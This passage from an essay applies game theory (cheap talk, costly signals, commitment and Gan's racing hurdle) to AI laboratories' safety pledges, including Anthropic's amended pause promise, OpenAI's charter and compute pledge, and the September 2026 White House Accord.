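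Warnings can also backfire, even when they come with proof. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, which makes the warning more than cheap talk. The evidence helps defenders prepare, but it also gives the rival a clue about how far the laboratory's research has progressed. If the clue is alarming enough, the rival sometimes brings forward its next investment. The most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they withhold their warnings more often.

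Crawford (1998) notes in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that a sender sometimes does worse than it would if it could commit to telling the truth. A careful developer in a stag hunt is in this position and would give up the ability to lie about its plans if its rival would then believe it.

### Two tests for a promise

Talk about intentions differs from talk about types, because the speaker may not have acted yet and the listener's reaction may change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for whether a listener should believe a stated intention.

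A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and Susan says that she is going to a particular restaurant. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, which makes her message self-committing. If she were planning to eat somewhere else, she would not want to send him to the wrong place, so her message is also self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin expect Roberto to believe it.

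The same tests apply to Row's promise "I will play Safe". Whether the promise passes each test depends on the payoff from being the only developer to cut safety, holding everything else in the running example fixed.

| Payoff from cutting safety alone | If Column believes the promise, does Row want to keep it? | If Row plans to play Fast, does it still want Column to believe the promise? |
|---|---|---|
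| 8 (prisoner's dilemma) | No, 8 beats 6 | Yes, it gets 8 instead of 3 |
| 5 (stag hunt) | Yes, 6 beats 5 | Yes, it gets 5 instead of 3 |
| 3 (stag hunt) | Yes, 6 beats 3 | It doesn't care, since it gets 3 either way |
| 2 (stag hunt) | Yes, 6 beats 2 | No, it gets 2 instead of 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the promise fails both tests. With a payoff of 5 it is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a developer that intends to cut safety still gains from a rival that doesn't. The promise passes both tests only when the payoff drops below 3, because a developer that cuts safety would then rather have a careless rival than a careful one. That could happen if customers left a careless company as soon as a safer one was available.

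### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talk is useless in the 5 case, although Safe/Safe is an equilibrium there. Row would say "I will play Safe" whether it meant to play Safe or Fast, so Column learns nothing from hearing it and has no reason to change its plans.

Aumann's own example has two hunters. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag makes sense only for a hunter who is at least 87.5 percent sure that the other will do the same, so this is a harder case than the running example, where the threshold is 75 percent.

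Farrell and Rabin concede that the objection has force but suspect that talk "will do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. Farrell gave a reason in a 1988 paper, which is that it matters whether a player chooses its move before or after its message. If Row has already decided to play Fast when it chooses its message, Aumann is right that the message means nothing. But suppose Row speaks while it is still undecided. If Row expects Column to believe its promise to play Safe, it gets 6 from Safe and 5 from Fast, so it keeps its word. If Column reasons the same way, it is right to believe Row.

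Both arguments are valid, and each describes a set of beliefs that would confirm itself. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, sums up the dispute as a disagreement about what makes a promise credible. Farrell requires only that it be self-committing, while Aumann requires that it also be self-signalling. Schlag and Vida (2015) later developed a theory of credible communication that treats talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions.

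This dispute can arise only if there is more than one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one, Row would break its promise to cooperate even if it spoke first and Column believed it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing doesn't include talk, but the same logic suggests that talk would be most useful at intermediate levels of risk, where both racing and pacing are equilibria.

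### What happens in the laboratory

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, tested talk in both games, mostly on undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each participant played ten rounds of each game, with a new partner every round. In the sessions with talk, from the second round on, the computer picked one player in each pair to announce an action, but that player didn't have to take it.

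In the prisoner's dilemma, talk raised the rate of cooperation from 22 to 40 percent, although standard theory predicts no cooperation with or without talk. In the stag hunt, talk raised the share of pairs who chose the same action from 51 to 84 percent. Some of those pairs both chose the inferior option, but the rate of cooperation also rose, from 61 to 84 percent.

Promises were much more reliable in the stag hunt, where players who had promised to cooperate did so 92 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Listeners seemed to know this, since 98 percent of them cooperated after hearing a promise in the stag hunt, compared with 50 percent in the prisoner's dilemma.

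Duffy and Feltovich also ran sessions in which one player saw what the other had done in the previous round, against a different opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produced 40 percent cooperation, about the same as talk. Past actions in that game matched the player's next move 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for messages, but in the stag hunt messages predicted behaviour better than past actions did.

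Their stag hunt can't settle whether Aumann was right, however, because a player who defected earned 55 points (the 3 in the table above) whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain from misleading the partner.

In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) compared a game of that kind with one where Aumann's objection applies. In both games, two players at the University of Manchester announced their intentions at the same time before choosing, and each earned 1,000 points if both took the risky option. In the first game, the safe option always paid 800. In the second, it paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, so a player who meant to play safe still wanted the partner to take the risk.

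The small change in payoffs greatly affected whether players did what they had announced. When both players had announced the risky option, both chose it 93 percent of the time in the version where safety always paid 800, and 25 percent of the time in the other version. In that other version, talk also raised the share of pairs who chose different actions from 27 to 47 percent, and in each of those pairs the player who took the risk earned nothing.

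Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a very different result with students in Barcelona. He used three stag hunts to which Aumann's objection applies, one of them with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Depending on the game, a player needed 67 to 87.5 percent trust in the other to take the risk, a range that includes the running example's 75. One player in each pair marked an intention on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose.

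With these messages, pairs reached the better equilibrium 86 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent without communication. Senders promised the risky option in 95 percent of cases and kept 94 percent of those promises. The amount of trust required made almost no difference.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having some senders record their action before they wrote their message, and everyone knew this. Pairs then reached the better equilibrium only 38 percent of the time. Behaviour varied widely between groups, and on the most cautious statistical test this result did not differ significantly from play without messages. The payoffs and the available words were the same in both orders, so a purely logical version of Aumann's argument can't explain the gap.

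The table shows how often pairs reached the better equilibrium in these two experiments.

| Experiment | Does Aumann's objection apply? | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, safe option always pays 800 | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, safe option pays 900 or 700 | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message before action | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, action before message | Yes | 16% | 38% |

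It's hard to say why the Manchester and Barcelona results differ so much. The payoffs aren't the reason, because Charness ran extra sessions with the 900/700 payoffs and his participants still reached the better equilibrium 84 percent of the time. He had one player send a message on paper, while Clark and colleagues had both players send messages at once by computer. The students may also have expected different things from one another. AI developers make statements to each other in both directions, which is closer to the Manchester design, where talk had less effect.

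A promise that passes both tests doesn't guarantee success either. Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which the safe option paid 700 against a risk-taker and 900 against another cautious player, so a player who meant to play safe now had a reason to say so. Pairs who both announced the risky option kept to it in 18 of 25 cases. But fewer than half of all announcements were for the risky option, and most players used talk to agree on the worse equilibrium, the safe 900.

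Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether his participants simply felt bound by what they had written, and found that they didn't. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept only 10 percent of those promises, and both players cooperated in only 2 percent of rounds. As the theory predicts, the same kind of written promise that worked in the stag hunt rarely led to cooperation here. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar design with pairs of language models in place of students.

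### Why people keep promises, and whether companies would

Players in Pittsburgh kept half of their promises. Given how senders actually behaved, a listener who heard a promise to cooperate could expect about 61 points from defecting and 41 from cooperating. Half of the listeners cooperated anyway, so they weren't simply maximizing their winnings.

Farrell and Rabin suggest that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes are really playing a coordination game. They behave as if they get something extra from mutual cooperation, so each wants to cooperate if the other does. Many people also seem to dislike lying. In the running example, suppose both developers have promised Safe and that breaking a promise feels as bad as losing *k* points. A developer that chooses Fast then gets 8 − *k* points if its rival chooses Safe and 3 − *k* if its rival chooses Fast.

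If *k* is less than 2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2 and 3 it becomes a stag hunt, and above 3 Safe is strictly dominant. People who keep their promises for this reason don't refute the argument about cheap talk, because it assumes that words don't affect payoffs, and theirs do. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies messages that lower the sender's payoff when they are false, and finds that when the reduction is tiny the model behaves almost like pure cheap talk.

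The laboratory stakes were small enough that even mild guilt could affect whether players kept their promises. In Pittsburgh, a player who broke a promise gained 10 cents on average if the partner cooperated and 30 cents if the partner didn't. In Barcelona the gains were about 20 and 40 cents, and people broke nine promises out of ten. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that people break promises more often when they gain more by it. But an AI developer that breaks a promise may win most of a very large market. For guilt alone to outweigh that, the people in charge would need far stronger scruples than players needed to keep their promises in these experiments.

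A company's decisions also involve many people. The executive who makes a promise may leave, and a successor may feel no guilt about breaking it. Timing may also be a problem. A developer that buys its chips and schedules its next training run before announcing a cautious approach is in the same position as Charness's senders who acted first.

Some evidence suggests that cheap talk can still matter. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms that dominate a market, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The offer isn't self-signalling, because each firm profits when the other cuts output, whatever it does itself. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages such talk between competitors about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult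 and would need government support.

Those two firms interact repeatedly, however, so each can punish the other for cheating, and restraint can be an equilibrium even without communication. The same caution applies to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which players chatted before or during a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a person or an AI system. Players who announced that they would cooperate as long as the other did followed through about nine times in ten or more, but in a repeated game, keeping one's word can be in one's own interest.

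The statements of September 2026 were also vaguer than the promises students made in the experiments in Pittsburgh, Manchester and Barcelona. Every message in those experiments named one of two actions, and the other player found out minutes later whether the sender had kept to it. Hassabis wrote that the details "need working through", and Berkowitz points out that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" means.

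## Public safety pledges and costly signals

Careful and ruthless developers can both say that they value safety, so rivals learn nothing from hearing it. They might learn something if making the claim required a sacrifice. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when this works. In its model, employers can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. A degree teaches nothing useful, but productive people find it easier to earn. It can therefore require enough study that the higher wage makes it worthwhile only for productive applicants, and employers can rely on such a degree. If both kinds of applicant found studying equally hard, employers would learn nothing from the degree.

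In the previous section's example, Column thought there was a 60 percent chance that Row was careful, but would play Safe only if that chance was at least 75 percent. The table shows how much each kind of Row gains if Column trusts it.

| | Careful Row | Ruthless Row |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if Column trusts it | 6 | 8 |
| Payoff if Column doesn't | 3 | 3 |
| Most it would pay for trust | 3 | 5 |

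The ruthless developer would pay more to be trusted, because it plans to exploit the trust. Row therefore can't prove it is careful by burning money, since a ruthless Row would match any sum a careful one would burn. A costly signal has to cost a careful developer less than 3 and a ruthless one more than 5. A safety programme priced at 5.5 would qualify if it were worth 3 points to a careful developer and nothing to a ruthless one.

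### Costs already paid and costs of breaking one's word

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways a government can convince other states that it is willing to fight. It can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which uses money it can't get back whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public threat, so that backing down would embarrass its leader in front of voters.

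Sunk costs can reveal a player's type, but they don't affect its later choice. Tying hands does, by adding a penalty for breaking a promise, and a player that keeps its word loses nothing. As with guilt in the previous section, a penalty above 2 is enough to make even a ruthless Row keep its promise when Column plays Safe, so Column no longer needs to know which kind of developer it faces. A penalty of just over 2, which no player ends up incurring, can replace more than 5 points of sunk costs.

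The promise hurts Row if Column plays Fast anyway. Row then gets 0 if it keeps the promise, but could have had 3 without it. Fearon found a similar trade-off for states. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

Most of what developers do to show they care about safety fits one of these two methods. Safety spending is a sunk cost, but it is a weak signal when the work also improves the product. Even a ruthless developer wants a model that follows instructions, so it would pay for some alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) anyway. Safeguards that turn away paying customers are more convincing.

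Publishing safety research is also irreversible, but here one type of developer loses more than the other. A developer that cares only about its lead is worse off when rivals use its results, while a careful one may be glad that the rivals' models become safer.

Reputation ties a company's hands, since staff who joined because of a practice may leave if the company drops it. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices decided their choice, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this approach but worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice that didn't sway them, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

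A company's founding documents can tie its hands as well, provided that somebody other than its managers can block a change to them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

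Anthropic's safety pledge was easy to make in 2023, when language models were mostly chat interfaces and the company left the higher levels of safeguards largely undefined. Keeping it later took some effort. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which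 it says it can't commit to alone. It still promises to delay development in certain situations, depending on what competitors are doing.

In the running example, this is the fear of playing Safe against a Fast rival and getting 0. Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons: the US government had moved slowly on safety, and some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for any single company to implement. The company also wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found it harder to notice a quiet dilution.

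Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to choose some of its directors. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company's governance can veto one. By the end of May 2026, it had issued three further versions. A developer in this position never has to break its promise, because it can amend the promise first. The promise therefore binds the developer only to the extent that amending it would harm the developer, and that harm may be much smaller than the harm from an open breach.

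The amendment did damage trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The amendment may therefore have made other developers' promises less believable too. Investors seem to have been less troubled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

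One of Anthropic's board members described the old approach in terms close to Fearon's, writing that the new system responds more flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and he ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be released. No one had a similar role in holding Anthropic to its original promise.

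### Two promises from OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more radical promise. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

If rivals believed this promise, it could change the race a great deal, because a developer that expects help from its closest competitor has less reason to rush. But making the promise required almost no sacrifice in 2018, when AGI seemed far off, and OpenAI could easily avoid keeping it. The company decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI, so outsiders would struggle to prove a breach. Despite its name, the charter is a statement of principles, not the company's governing legal document, so OpenAI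 can rewrite it.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a new team to work on this. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

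OpenAI's promise of computing power was specific enough that a breach could be identified, but outsiders couldn't see how the company allocated its computers. They learned of the shortfall only when insiders left and talked. The shortfall did some harm to OpenAI's reputation among its staff. Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, although the compute dispute may have been only one of several reasons they left. The risk of losing two leading researchers evidently wasn't enough to make OpenAI provide the promised computing power.

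### Statements by staff and chief executives

By the latest count, 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 staff statement. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Signing may have been risky for junior employees, but much less so once their bosses signed. The signatories ask the government to act but don't promise to do anything themselves.

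The statement could still help in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each company can also see from the signatures how many of its own staff might object if it rushed ahead, which could deter it from breaking later promises.

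In Amodei's September essay, Anthropic made only one commitment on its own, which was to let outside evaluators in. This exposes the company to embarrassment if they find something, and so makes its other promises more damaging to break. The essay is vaguer about what pacing means. Amodei writes that it means taking "adequate time" to make models safe, not halting training or technical progress. Without an agreed standard for what is adequate, a rival that endorsed the essay could keep its current schedule and claim to be pacing.

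The endorsements alone required no sacrifice from the chief executives. OpenAI seems to be giving up more by delaying its public listing until it can "make confident safety decisions", in Sam Altman's words. But Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately gives up less by staying off the stock market, so the delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety first.

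Amodei says in his second essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A sacrifice works as a signal only if rivals can see that the company had a choice and how much it gave up.

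### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

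- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

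The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

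The new dates make the accord less like cheap talk, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. Nobody could date a breach of a general promise to value safety. The government has also applied some pressure: in October its AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that embarrassed the president might lose contracts or face stricter rules. But the threat is unspecified, so rivals would find it hard to judge how much it matters, and the administration could easily drop it.

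The bigger weakness is in what the companies promised. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets them decide how far their own oversight extends (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Auditors can only check a company's conduct against a standard, and each company will set its own minimum. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops a model, so a developer could meet every deadline and still give its safety staff too little time, which counts as playing Fast in the running example.

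### When evidence of danger looks self-serving

A developer might hope to persuade its rivals with evidence instead of promises. Anthropic hoped to do this when it wrote its original policy. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the company would add safeguards and use what it had learned to convince other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. The company took precautions anyway, but it concedes that its uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for action by everyone else.

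Even clear evidence can fail to persuade a lab if it comes from a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives evidence has to consider that its rival may be exaggerating to slow it down.

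A hypothetical example shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a new training method is dangerous at 20 percent. The sender's test raises an alarm in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of safe ones. If the rival believes the sender always reports honestly, an alarm raises its estimate to 69 percent. If the rival believes the sender would also announce an alarm half the time when its test found nothing, the same announcement raises the estimate to only 30 percent. The rival discounts an honest lab's alarm as much as a dishonest lab's because it can't tell them apart.

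The paper finds that a lab that picks out its most alarming evidence to share can undermine trust in everything it shares. The labs can also get stuck in a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay as it is after conditions change). Each lab is so afraid of losing its place in the race that it sets too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

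Warnings are most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. In the example above, if the sceptical rival runs an equally good test and also gets an alarm, its estimate rises from 30 to 80 percent. This suggests that a worried lab should share its testing methods along with its results. The lab may be reluctant to do so because, as in Ding's model, a rival can also learn from evidence of danger how far the lab's research has got.

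### The case for pledges

Pledges may be worth making even if few are binding. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging this and with making its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of releasing a model. We don't know how much of this would have happened anyway, since all three companies faced the same public worries at the same time. But once several companies have a written policy, a company without one is expected to explain why.

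Critics can also hold a company to a written promise. When Anthropic changed its policy, journalists could quote the old text beside the new one, and the company had to explain the change in public. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release an AI system that gets better and safer with time. The first to release takes the larger share of the market, so both release earlier than a firm with no competitor would. In this model, public scrutiny could be enough to sustain voluntary promises to wait if everyone can observe the promises and detect a breach. OpenAI's compute promise did not meet the second condition, because nobody outside the company could check whether it was kept.

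Pledges can also prepare the way for laws, since legislators may find it easier to require something that leading companies already do. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act drew on the companies' frameworks, but they mainly adopted the duty to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Qi notes that SB 53 requires disclosure but no testing of quality. Publishing a plan is almost as easy for a ruthless developer as for a careful one, so rivals learn little from it, although the plan may make later lapses easier to spot.

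Mowshowitz's deeper objection to leading by example is that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race for other companies to copy it, and its presence there pushes them to go faster. He thinks this is a bad trade if the safety practices that spread are inadequate, and that a company could set the same example from second place. In the second essay, Amodei responds by asking for a federal law that includes, at a minimum, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

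## What one developer's binding commitment does to its rivals

Anthropic was able to amend its promise to pause, and OpenAI can rewrite its charter. Suppose a developer could make a promise it couldn't take back, for example by handing control of its training runs to an outside body it couldn't dismiss. What would its rivals do?

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such moves in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Having more options can't hurt someone who decides alone, but it can hurt a player in a game, because rivals take those options into account. An army can benefit from burning the bridge behind it, because an enemy that knows the army can't retreat may call off an attack that depended on the defenders running away.

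A developer's commitment will change a rival's plans only if the rival can verify it, the developer can't quickly reverse it, and it comes before the rival has committed to its own course. OpenAI's promise of computing power failed the first condition because outsiders couldn't see how the company used its computers, and Anthropic's promise to pause failed the second. A promise could also come too late, since a rival that has already trained its next model can't respond by training it more carefully.

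Even a commitment that meets all these conditions may not help the developer that makes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Row is bound to Safe, Column's best reply is still Fast, so Row gets 0 instead of 3.

The same commitment works in the stag hunt. Against a rival committed to Safe, Column gets 6 from Safe and 5 from Fast, so it plays Safe, and both developers reach the better equilibrium even though only one of them is bound. Column has to be at least 75 percent sure that the commitment will hold.

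Row may not know which kind of rival it faces. If it binds itself to Safe, it gets 6 against a rival with stag hunt payoffs and 0 against one that always plays Fast. If mutual distrust would otherwise leave both at Fast/Fast, where Row gets 3, Row does better by binding itself when the rival is more than 50 percent likely to be the first kind. Choosing Safe without a visible commitment requires a probability above 75 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 60 percent should therefore bind itself if it can and otherwise play Fast.

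### When rivals can adjust their speed

Column has only two choices, but real developers can speed up or slow down by degrees. A commitment might therefore change a rival's behaviour without making that rival fully careful.

Suppose a developer's best speed, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 20 plus 0.6 times its rival's speed. Two such developers settle at 50 each. If one binds itself to 30, the other's best speed drops to 38. Suppose instead that the best speed is 80 minus 0.6 times the rival's. The two again settle at 50, but if one binds itself to 30, the other speeds up to 62. Economists call the speeds *strategic complements* in the first case and *strategic substitutes* in the second. A developer considering a one-sided commitment needs to know which case it is in, and it can't tell just by watching both developers race at 50.

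A rival that no longer fears being overtaken can do more testing, but one that had almost given up on winning might now see a chance. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic that one-sided slowdowns could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists teach, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well. All of them can end up better off, including the one that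 committed. Speeds in this model are therefore complements, at least in the cases where commitment helps. The economists claim only that commitment devices and other policies can improve welfare "in some environments".

Adding firms makes the race riskier, because each then puts a larger share of its resources into speed. In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the market is below a critical size. Above that size they expect to lose, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's suicide region rests on the same reasoning.

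The critical size matters for proposals to restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AI safer, because the firms have enough for both speed and safety.

According to UChicago Harris, a government AI project designed to put safety ahead of speed could also encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Such a project would have no commercial reason to break its commitment, though a government worried about a foreign rival might break it for other reasons.

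The model could also explain the chief executives' statements in September, which David Sacks suspected were a bid for regulatory capture, in a different way. A firm that wants to be careful, but would lose too much by being careful alone, has an honest reason to want rules that bind everyone. Unfortunately, a firm seeking protection from smaller competitors would ask for rules too.

### The racing hurdle

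Gan calculates how much a lab gains from speed, and so how large a safety benefit the lab would need before accepting a delay. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* identical labs chooses what share of its computing power to put into research and keeps that share constant throughout the period.

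If a catastrophe happens at any lab, every lab loses everything. Otherwise each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win, and κ (kappa) measures how much more likely. At the value Gan uses, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a *cumulative hazard*, where a total of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. *V* is how much that total falls if every lab takes one month longer. Suppose a single lab is deciding whether to finish a month sooner.

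1. Its extra speed adds *V*/*N* to the total, because it runs only one of the *N* projects. That hazard threatens all the labs, but the lab counts only the threat to itself.
2. It receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate.
3. It also becomes likelier to win. Starting from a chance of 1/*N*, a month's lead adds κ(*N* − 1)/*N*² to its probability of winning. Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, (Π + *NB*)/*N*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*).
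4. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, so *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least this much in reduced hazard. If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, they all finish together, so nobody gains or loses odds of winning, and the rule takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle is then just

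*V* = *r*.

Gan's example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. An 8.3 percent reduction here means subtracting 0.083 from the cumulative hazard. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a racing lab would refuse a month's delay unless it lowered that chance by about two percentage points, while a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough under the common rule.

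In this example the labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff cuts the research share to almost nothing, which extends the time to finish to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk falls to 47 percent.

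Promises alone wouldn't keep the labs to the common rule. Under that rule, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent it would take for a lab to hold back on its own. Each lab would therefore gain by speeding up, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than as estimates. He takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs choose the 50 percent research share he started from. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, still about seven times the common rule's. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle at 50 percent. The gap between the two formulas is better supported than the 8.3 figure, because the gap arises whenever labs share a danger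 and compete for a prize.

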